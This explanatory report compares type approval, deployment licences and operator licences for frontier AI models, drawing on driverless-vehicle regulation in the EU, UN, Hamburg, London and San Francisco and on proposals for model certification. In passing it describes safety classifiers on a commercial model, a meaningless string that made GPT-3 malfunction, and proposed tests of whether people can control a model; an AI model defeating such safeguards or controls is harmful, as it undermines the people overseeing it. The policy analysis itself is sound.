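# Should frontier AI be approved as a type, per deployment, or both?

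## What is a type approval, and what is a deployment licence?

A government that wants to check a risky product before people use it can examine the design once and allow every copy. Or it can examine each use, or the organisation that runs the product. It can also combine these approaches.

Type approval is an authority's finding that a design meets the rules, and it covers every unit that conforms to that design. A deployment licence is permission to use a product in a particular setting, for a particular purpose or group of users. An operator licence is permission given to an organisation based on its competence and procedures. Governments now face a choice among these approaches for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The AI counterpart of type approval is model certification, a single finding about a model that covers all its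 copies and uses, within stated limits.

### The parts of a type approval

Type approval is best documented for cars. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines it as the procedure by which a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or part meets the legal and technical requirements. A "type" is a group of vehicles that share a listed set of features, and it can contain variants and versions. A manufacturer applies once for each type, in one member state, and cannot take a refused type to another member state's authority. The authority must also reject an application for a refused type under a new name if the changes are too small to make it a new type.

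To get a type of car approved, the manufacturer submits a folder of data, drawings and photographs and supplies vehicles that represent the type. Laboratories designated by the authority test these vehicles rather than every car. Where the rules give a range of values for a test, the laboratory may pick any value in the range, so a manufacturer cannot tune the car to one known setting. The authority and its laboratories can also demand whatever access to the car's software and algorithms they consider necessary. The authority must refuse a design that presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every requirement.

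The resulting certificate contains a unique number, the file, the test results and any restrictions. Restrictions matter most for parts. If a component works only in combination with other parts of the vehicle, the authority limits the approval accordingly and states the fitting conditions in the certificate. The European Union also provides for vehicles built in stages by different companies. One company builds a base vehicle, and another finishes or converts it, then applies for approval of its own stage with the earlier certificate and full details of its changes.

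Conformity of production is the check that later units match the approved sample, without which the approval would mean little. Under the revised 1958 Agreement on vehicle approvals (United Nations, 2016), the authority must confirm before granting approval that the manufacturer's controls can keep production in line with the type. The manufacturer then tests its output at agreed intervals and keeps the records. EU authorities also take their own samples at the factory, at least once every three years where no other interval applies. The manufacturer, not the authority, issues each car with a certificate of conformity. If production stops matching the type, the authority must get it corrected or withdraw the approval.

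In return, the manufacturer gets an approval that every other country applying the same UN regulation must accept without further testing. For an unusual vehicle, such as a prototype on a road-test programme, a manufacturer can instead seek an individual approval that covers only that vehicle.

Under self-certification, officials do not check products before they go on the market. As the United Nations agreement defines it, the manufacturer certifies that each product conforms, and officials may check this afterwards by taking random samples from the market. The technical rules can be identical to those under type approval.

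### Licences for a use, licences for an operator

A type approval applies to a product wherever it goes, while a licence is tied to a holder or a purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", and gives examples of both from other fields. In the United States, anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, valid only for that purpose, and must fly under special restrictions. European banks need a licence to operate, and supervisors can revoke it. The US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins combine elements of both. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections.

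The vocabulary is not settled. Anderljung and colleagues use "deployment license" for permission to release a frontier model widely, which the developer would get by showing compliance with a set of safety standards. One license would cover many later uses, so it is closer to model certification than to a licence to use the model in a particular hospital or bank. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use "approval regulation" for a requirement that a company demonstrate safety before the government lets it market a product. They say a government could require approval for AI at three points: before training, before the weights are published, and before customers get access to the model over the internet.

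Existing regimes often require more than one permission. Mark and Scher point to US aviation, where a type certificate covers an aircraft's design and a separate production certificate allows a company to manufacture copies. A company that wants to build and operate a nuclear reactor must meet one set of requirements for a construction permit and another for an operating licence.

Prior approval keeps a product off the market if the authority never answers, whereas a reporting duty lets it go on sale unless the authority acts to stop it. Prior approval is easy to confuse with weaker duties to test a product, report on it or publish the results, and a company may run exactly the same tests under both regimes. The penalties under the weaker duties can still be severe, including fines, public naming of offenders and bans, but they come after the product has gone on sale.

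### Models, systems and weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use it. Similarly, the glossary of *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance*, from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), defines a model as a component. Customers nearly always use a system, which includes standing instructions from the developer, filters, and perhaps tools such as a web browser or a calculator.

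Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, usually to suit it to one kind of work, and it changes the model's weights. Adding new tools or instructions changes the system around the model but not the weights. A downstream modifier is an organisation, other than the original developer, that alters a model and then uses or supplies it.

Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do, or for whom. Some are in the model's weights, such as training to refuse certain requests. Others are outside them, such as filters, monitoring and checks on who may open an account. The difference matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because the download includes the refusal training but not the filters.

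Lawmakers often identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and required companies training models above it to report to the government, but not to wait for approval. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers build capable models below any fixed threshold.

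### Where the product ends

A model is easier to certify than a car in one respect, because copies of its weights are exact. An authority could confirm that two files match by comparing their digital fingerprints, without visiting a factory. Two cars of one type are never quite identical, so much of vehicle law deals with conformity of production, which means checking that the cars a manufacturer builds match the approved type.

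But identical weights can behave quite differently in different products. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model answers the flagged requests. That happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. On offensive hacking tasks, by contrast, Fable made no progress in a test mode where the classifiers blocked requests outright, though the testers were not trying to get round the safeguards. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers, with the cybersecurity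 safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

Safeguards can also change results in areas they are not meant to affect. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out a footnote in Anthropic's results for the September versions of the two products. Fable scored about five points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic kept the same arrangement in November, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply through a verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

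Tools and memory also affect how well a model performs. Anthropic found that letting Fable 5 keep notes in a file improved its play in a card game three times as much as the same change improved an older model's.

So an authority that wanted to certify Fable would have to decide what the type includes. If the type is only the weights, Fable and Mythos are a single type, and the authority has to consider what the model can do without any safeguards. If the type also includes the safeguards, they are two types, and a developer that adjusts a filter may have created a third. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the 2023 executive order's broad definition of a dangerous model applied even where the developer supplied the model with technical measures to prevent misuse.

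### Four uses of one model

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a frontier model and offers it as a public chatbot, with filters and refusal training. A hospital group pays to have the model fine-tuned on its own records and guidelines, and its doctors use the result to draft notes and check doses. A software company uses the original weights to build a coding agent that can run commands, edit files and access the internet for hours with little supervision. A year later, the developer publishes the original weights for anyone to download.

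| Use | Model certification would examine | A deployment licence would examine | An operator licence would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | What the model can do, and its safeguards if they are part of the certified type | Use by the general public, including children and people in distress | The developer's monitoring and its response to incidents |
| Hospital fine-tune | Whether the altered weights still belong to the certified type | Error rates on this group's patients, and whether a doctor checks each draft | The hospital group's staff training and clinical procedures |
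| Coding agent | The same weights as the chatbot, so nothing new unless the certificate limits tools | What the agent can reach, what it can change, and who can stop it | The software company's security and record-keeping |
| Open weights | What the model can do after someone removes its safeguards | The act of release, or else each later use separately | Each organisation that runs a copy |

Under self-certification, the developer would run its own tests and declare the model compliant, and officials could sample it later. They could easily sample the chatbot by opening an account, but they would need the hospital group's cooperation to sample its version.

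Conformity of production also differs across the four cases. The chatbot and the coding agent run on files that should match the certified one exactly. The hospital's file will not match, because the fine-tuning was meant to change the weights, so an authority would need another way to judge whether the difference matters. The published weights match on the day of release, but people will then keep altered copies on their own machines, which the authority cannot inspect without knowing who has them.

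For the hospital and the coding agent, an applicant could support its licence application with a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The hospital group can describe its context down to the wards and the staff on duty, but a developer that publishes a model's weights does not know most of the contexts in which people will run the model.

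## How are driverless vehicles approved, and who licenses their operators and routes?

A driverless taxi usually needs several permissions before it can carry a paying passenger. One authority may examine the vehicle and its software, another may decide which streets it can use, and another may decide whether the company can sell rides. Suppose a manufacturer builds a van with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving, and wants to run it as a taxi in Hamburg, London and San Francisco. Even if the vans were identical, the manufacturer would deal with different authorities in each city, and they would ask for different evidence.

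In every jurisdiction, the manufacturer must first define the van's operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving system is meant to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day. This van's domain might be city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow. The manufacturer chooses the domain, and a wider one takes more work to prove safe.

### The design under the new UN rules

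On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries differ on who should check a vehicle. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that apply the 1958 Agreement, most of which use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, which relies on self-certification.

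Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's own safety work than on tests with fixed pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Part of the review therefore covers the company, which must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and reducing risks from development until the last van leaves service. Auditors must check that the system works.

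The manufacturer must also write a safety case for the van. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the van gives way to cyclists at every kind of junction in its domain, and support this with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Because much of the evidence comes from simulation, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible. The authority can then run its own tests, and draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let it choose situations inside the van's domain, at the edge of the domain or outside it. If the van is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to analyse the cause and, if the driving system played a part, show what had been fixed before the van could be approved.

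The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers can choose how to show this. Under further draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, they can compare the system with data on real drivers or with a description of how a good driver behaves, and neither method is presumed to be better.

This flexibility lets the rules cover technologies that nobody has built yet, but it leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and disagree, with no test score to settle the matter. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in the adopted text that have no matching assessment step, and assessment steps that have no matching requirement, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs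 (2026).

After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vans and report safety-relevant events, and each van must record data for investigators. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, considers this stage the most important. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology, and said the true test would be experience on the road.

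Monitoring would be most useful if it found problems before anyone was hurt. In October, the European Commission presented research on possible warning signs, using recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the drivers were human, and an automated system may fail in ways that following distance does not reveal.

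Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified countries that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. The treaty procedure is slower than the "roughly one month" that UN News expected. A country that accepts the regulation can still notify the UN that it will not apply it from the date it takes effect.

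The Global Technical Regulation does not apply in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not adopt it. China's representative told the session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement will cover driving systems, as it already does other vehicle approvals. But a driving system, unlike a headlamp, has to obey local traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers contact the authorities wherever they intend to sell or operate the system. If they later entered a country they had not notified, they would need a revised or extended approval. The drafting group lists mutual recognition and thresholds for software updates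 as topics to review.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union set its own rules without waiting for the UN. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for type approval of driverless systems in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, which covers the taxi; driving a fixed route between two points; and parking without a driver.

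This regulation is more specific than the UN texts. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the van must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the van must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the van must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than:

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

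Here v is the speed at which the van is closing on the other vehicle, β is how hard the van can brake, ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the time its brakes take to reach full force. For a van whose passengers all wear seat belts, β is 6 metres per second squared and τ is 0.3 seconds, so the threshold at a closing speed of 50 km/h is 1.41 seconds. If passengers may stand, hard braking could injure them, so the regulation bases the threshold on much gentler braking, which raises it to 3.05 seconds. The same driving software must therefore meet different thresholds in a taxi and in a shuttle bus, so even approval of a design depends on assumptions about how the vehicle will be used.

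The suggested target for overall safety, given in a footnote, is one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the van adds no unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven services. No one could confirm the target figure by road testing before launch. A fleet of 1,500 vans, each driving 16 hours a day, would take almost 14 months to complete ten million hours, and a single death would prove little. The authority therefore relies on scenarios, audits and the manufacturer's safety argument. It also makes spot checks to see whether the company follows the processes it describes, and can test any requirement itself. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

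The manufacturer must also submit an operating manual, which the authority attaches to the certificate. The manual specifies for the taxi company what maintenance the van needs, when it must not run, and whether it needs a remote operator. Remote operators may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary van proposes, but they may not drive the van.

Approval does not yet allow mass production of robotaxis. The special scheme for driverless vehicles limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year across the Union, which the European Commission (2026) called the biggest remaining barrier. In May 2025, the European Commission (2025) planned to lift the limit for all uses by 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, opened the way to unlimited numbers only for automated parking at no more than 30 km/h.

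Even with EU approval, the manufacturer has to satisfy the German authorities, because member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services.

### Hamburg, London and San Francisco

The table shows the main decisions that the company would need in each city once the national systems are fully in operation.

| City | Decision | Who decides | Main evidence | What it covers |
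|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Vehicle operating permit | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Technical file, safety concept, tests | Every van of the type |
| Hamburg | Operating area | The authority named by state law | Whether the van suits these streets, and who supervises it | The van in a defined area |
| Hamburg | Registration | Local registration office | The operating permit and insurance | One van |
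| London | Vehicle authorisation | Transport secretary | Whether the van drives itself safely and legally | The vehicle, in stated places and circumstances |
| London | Operator licence | Transport secretary | The company's competence and standing | The company that runs the vans |
| London | Passenger-service permit | Transport secretary, with Transport for London's consent | Plans for the service, including access for disabled people | One service in a given area |
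| San Francisco | Self-certification | The manufacturer | Its own tests against federal vehicle standards | Every van it makes |
| San Francisco | Deployment permit | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Test results and the operational design domain | The manufacturer's fleet within that domain |
| San Francisco | Passenger-service permit | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | The DMV permit and a passenger safety plan | Rides for the public, and fares |

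Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the federal authority decides whether the van can drive itself, and the state authority decides whether it can do so on particular streets. The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes. The vehicle's keeper, here the taxi company, must have it checked regularly. To charge fares, the company needs a separate licence under the ordinary law on passenger transport.

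German authorities are still learning how to assess an operating area. In June 2026 TÜV, the German association of technical inspection bodies, staged a demonstration in Berlin with a research car from the Technical University of Munich. Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) compared the demonstration to a driving test for robotaxis. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that Moia, a Volkswagen company, began offering the public free rides in Hamburg in July, with safety operators still on board. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* (2026) suggests that driverless public transport could start in Germany in 2028.

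Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company behind an authorised vehicle, usually its manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how it drives. Where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for matters such as breakdowns and remote supervision. A permit for a passenger service replaces taxi, private-hire and bus licensing. If the service resembles a taxi service, the minister cannot grant the permit without the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

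Much of this system is not yet in place. In June 2025 the government said it would bring small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026, and planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. The passenger permits can also cover trials, so a pilot does not have to wait for the full vehicle authorisation system. *Europe opening up to self driving taxis*, an AFP report published by The News in June 2026, listed three groups planning London trials that year: Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and Baidu's Apollo Go.

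In San Francisco, the company would not need federal approval for its driving system. The manufacturer would itself certify that the van meets the vehicle standards of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A van without a steering wheel may need an exemption, and the usual exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA can investigate defects and order a recall if a company does not start one itself. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with safety cases among the proposed topics, but will take public comments until at least July 2027.

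In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To deploy, the manufacturer must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its stated operating conditions. The DMV's rewrite of these rules, first proposed in April 2025, sets minimum test mileages for each stage and allows narrower penalties than suspension, such as limits on fleet size, speed or area. The California Public Utilities Commission reviews the service, including how passengers get help, and regularly collects trip data.

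California cities issue no such permit, but they can object. In August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours, although the city's fire department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars getting in its way that year. State law has since given local officials some direct powers. Since July 2026 police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency services can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

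### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash tested the California system less than two months after the CPUC's vote. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 miles per hour.

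The second movement was a design fault. Cruise's software was supposed to pull over after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic. According to Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the crash, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that the woman was underneath it.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, which ended its driverless service in California. The DMV's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said that in their first meeting after the crash, Cruise had shown video only up to the initial stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers it hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, at times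 over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. On 7 November it filed a recall with NHTSA covering 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

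No permit review had found this fault. If Cruise's estimate was right, even several million miles of test driving would probably have missed it. The crash exposed it, and the company's own logs contained the explanation. The state stopped the service 22 days after the crash, but it had authority only over driving in California. The recall came 36 days after the crash and corrected every copy of the software, including in cars that had never driven in California. Both steps depended on the company's honesty. Cruise later paid penalties to the CPUC and NHTSA over its disclosures, and in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The following month, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

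### What each authority can find out

An authority that approves the design can examine things that no city could reasonably check, such as the software's structure, the credibility of the simulator and the manufacturer's records from every country. Its findings can protect people everywhere the van drives. But the authority relies on the manufacturer's description of where and in what conditions the van will drive. A description such as "urban streets in light rain" covers many cities, and would not show that a particular junction in Hamburg has a tram line, a school entrance and a badly placed loading bay.

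The authority that approves the operating area can inspect the junction and ask how the vans will get past roadworks or the crowd after a football match, though it will seldom be able to say why the software made a mistake. Operator licensing covers the dangers that come from how a company runs its vans. A van with a safe design can become unsafe if one remote supervisor has too many vehicles to watch or if nobody cleans the sensors, and the people who review the design cannot foresee how a particular company will run its depot in two years.

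Passenger permits deal with matters that have little to do with driving, such as whether a wheelchair user can book a ride, who responds when a passenger falls ill, and whether empty vans congest the city centre. The CPUC could have examined all of this at Cruise without learning how the company's software reacted to a side impact.

Incident reports are useful to all of these authorities, but only if they reach the right one. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. A local limit like this quickly reduces exposure while engineers look for the cause, but it doesn't protect people in Phoenix or Austin, where Cruise also ran driverless cars.

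### Duplication and local vetoes

Companies complain most about having to prove the same thing repeatedly. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the UN rules to reduce the confusion and extra work caused by fragmented national approaches. Europe is also trying to reduce the burden at the testing stage. Travel Tomorrow (2026) reported that ministers from 17 countries agreed on 8 June 2026 to work on common approval principles and coordinated permitting for large cross-border trials.

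Neither measure removes the local decision, and neither needs to, because most of the waste comes from authorities repeating each other's technical work. Hamburg has no reason to retest the van's emergency braking if it can rely on the federal finding, but that finding doesn't cover the tram line. Authorities could reasonably ask a manufacturer for one technical file and a short local supplement.

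Reusing evidence becomes harder when several companies share responsibility. In October 2026 a United Kingdom paper raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as regulators already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier that sold one system to several carmakers would then avoid repeated audits. The paper warned that dividing the requirements would be hard, that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It proposed that the system should still be validated in the actual vehicle.

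Local vetoes are harder to defend on safety grounds alone. Under the British Act, ministers could find a van safe and its operator competent, and Transport for London could still block the service. A city might do so to protect its existing taxi trade, and refusals by several cities could make a regional service impossible. The case for the veto is that a taxi service also uses kerb space, adds traffic and affects disabled passengers, and that national officials do not have to live with the results. In California, where cities could object but not refuse, San Francisco's fire chief had to argue with a state commission about blocked fire engines. A compromise would let cities set conditions on pick-up points, hours and emergency access, and require them to give reasons for any outright refusal.

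In the United States the dispute is over how much power the states should keep. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, is meant to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, so that companies don't have to deal with up to 50 sets of rules. But Congress would have to decide who could stop a fleet quickly, because in the Cruise case a state ordered the driverless cars off the road two weeks before the federal recall.

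## What is the case for certifying the model?

Supporters of model certification want an authority to examine a frontier model once, before hospitals, software companies and everyone else build on it. They reason that dangerous abilities lie largely in the weights, so a serious fault there can affect every use of the model. Few companies train such models, so few reviews would be needed, and those companies hold most of the evidence a reviewer would need. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copies, so the check has to come before release.

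In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compared frontier AI with the medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. They argued that drug approval depends on a product that is easy to identify, harms that reviewers know how to look for, and trials that the regulator can observe. They doubted that frontier AI met these conditions yet but thought it might in future.

### Dangerous abilities in shared weights

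Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early version of this case in 2023. They argued that rules for particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would miss some of the most serious risks. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the danger may come from anyone with an account, not from a hospital or bank that a regulator already supervises. A health authority could make the hospital group's version of a model safe without affecting what a criminal can get from the public chatbot.

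The developer may not know about the ability either. Anderljung and colleagues point to skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, that appeared abruptly as models grew, although researchers dispute how abrupt these jumps are. Users also find behavior testers missed. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that a meaningless string of letters made it malfunction.

But a model's abilities also depend on what people add to it. Carpenter and Ezell see the same difficulty that Fable and Mythos raised in telling where one product ends and a new one begins. They add that this difficulty makes evidence gathered after launch harder to use. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but reports about a hundred altered versions of a model may not be comparable.

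*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for the United States, would certify only the model, not the products built on it. Testers would try to draw out the model's worst behaviour using the techniques available to its intended users, including fine-tuning if customers will be able to do that. This gives a fair estimate of what people could do with the model at the time of the test, but better tools could later let them do more.

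The case is strongest for abilities that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as designing a pathogen. It is much weaker when the harm depends on context. The same copywriting skill can produce an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and testing the weights cannot show whether the hospital group's doctors check the doses.

### One fault in a thousand deployments

A serious fault in a model matters so much because every organisation that deploys the model shares it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing such a fault, and a review misses 20% of them. The chance that the model has a fault and the review misses it is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%. If 1,000 organisations deploy the model, there is a 2% chance that all of them have the fault and a 98% chance that none does.

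Suppose instead that the fault comes from how each organisation sets up its own product, independently of the others, with the same 10% and 20% figures. About 20 of the 1,000 deployments will then have the fault. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so the number will nearly always be between 7 and 33.

| | Fault in the shared weights | Independent faults in each deployment |
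|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty deployments | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 4.4 |
| Chance that no deployment is faulty | 98% | About 2 in a billion |
| Chance that all 1,000 are faulty | 2% | Practically zero |
| Reviews carried out | 1 | 1,000 |

Without any review, the expected number of faulty deployments would be 100 whether the faults were in the shared weights or in each organisation's set-up, but only a shared fault can make every deployment fail at once. If 20 hospitals lose a system, they can send patients to their neighbours, but not if every hospital loses it on the same day. Reviewing the shared weights is also far more efficient, because one review reduces the expected number of faulty deployments by 80, while reviewing one organisation's set-up reduces it by only 0.08.

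However, with a single review, one mistake by the reviewer affects everyone. A second team that also missed 20% of faults, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the 2% chance to 0.4%. If it used the same tests as the first team, it might find nothing new. The example also treats every deployment alike. A real flaw might be harmless in a program that drafts notes and dangerous in a coding agent. If it were dangerous in only one deployment in ten, there would be a 2% chance of 100 dangerous failures together, which is still far more likely than if the faults were independent.

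### How certification would work

Anderljung and colleagues recommended licensing only for the riskiest AI, and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. Besides the licence for wide release, they considered one for development, because companies often use models internally before launch and may never launch some of them. The development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training.

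They also proposed a first set of safety standards. A developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and for whether people could control it, let outside experts examine it, and choose safeguards to match the results. The developer would reassess the model if significant new information appeared after release. The group warned that a regulator without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Their suggested remedies included a waiting period before former officials could work for those companies.

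Salvador worked out a full procedure, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. It has two main gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, and covers any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train it.

To pass the first gate, the developer submits the model's design, its training data and timetable, and its safety and security measures. It also predicts how well the model will perform at set points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before authorising the training run.

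During training, the developer saves and tests intermediate versions of the model. If the results fall outside the predicted margins, the developer must revise its forecasts, and the authority can demand stronger security. The board can also halt the run, for instance if the model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training. Developers have a reason to forecast honestly, because they risk a pause if they guess too low and pay for protection they don't need if they guess too high.

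During the same months, the authority and the developer agree on a list of requirements and plan tests to show that the model meets each one. The FAA does something similar for aircraft and adds special conditions for unusual designs. It set 32 of these for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft. After training, the developer runs the tests. The authority has full access to the weights and repeats a sample of the tests. *Certified Safe* recommends that the developer not be told which tests are in the sample.

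If the model passes, the authority issues a "deployment card" that states where and how the developer may release it. Any other release is illegal. Inspections, incident reports and further testing continue while the model is in use, and the authority can suspend or revoke the certificate.

Even this certificate would not cover every use. A model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements on bias than one for the public. If a model fails a requirement, the developer can ask for a more limited release instead of changing the model. The check before deployment therefore partly regulates how the model is used, as a deployment licence would, although the developer holds the certificate and a hospital using the model doesn't need one.

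Salvador supports the aviation model by citing the safety record of US commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and mid-2024 with more than ten million flights a year. But airlines also had trained pilots, maintenance rules and air traffic control, so the record does not show how much approving aircraft designs contributed.

Salvador also graded 12 obstacles to the scheme, calling three "shallow", four "blurry" and five "deep". The deep ones include writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them, both central to any certification. Salvador graded unauthorised training as shallow, partly because the 2023 executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report them to the government. That order has since been revoked, so the grade now looks optimistic, though a data centre of that size is still hard to hide.

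### Few developers, frequent releases

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so an authority for these models would be much smaller than the FDA, which oversees around 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities and planned to spend $4.6 billion on medical product safety in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell agree that having few companies to regulate would help, and suggest that approval may only be practical in an industry with a manageable number of firms.

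The number may grow as training becomes more efficient. Gopher, the best model of 2021 by Salvador's account, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). By late 2023, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed it on a standard test of knowledge. Lowering the compute threshold to cover such efficient models would also cover many harmless ones, and Salvador considers the problem deep.

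A small number of companies can still mean many reviews. Salvador expected each developer to release a new generation every one or two years, but Anthropic released versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026. Some updates will be too small to need a full review, but the authority has to examine each update to be sure which ones are.

Delay is a central objection in Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published in May 2026. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, while AI companies often develop a model in months.

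Salvador's procedure would save time by planning the tests during training and letting the authority check results as they arrive. Many software tests are also quicker to repeat than a flight test or a clinical trial. But the FDA's final review of a drug takes six to ten months after all the trials have finished. A final review of that length would alone take longer than the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

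A legal deadline for approval would limit the delay but make the process somewhat less safe. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Even 60 days is a third of an AI model's time at the frontier if a better one will replace it in six months. If all companies wait equally long, none falls behind the others, but customers get every model two months later, and a foreign competitor may not have to wait at all.

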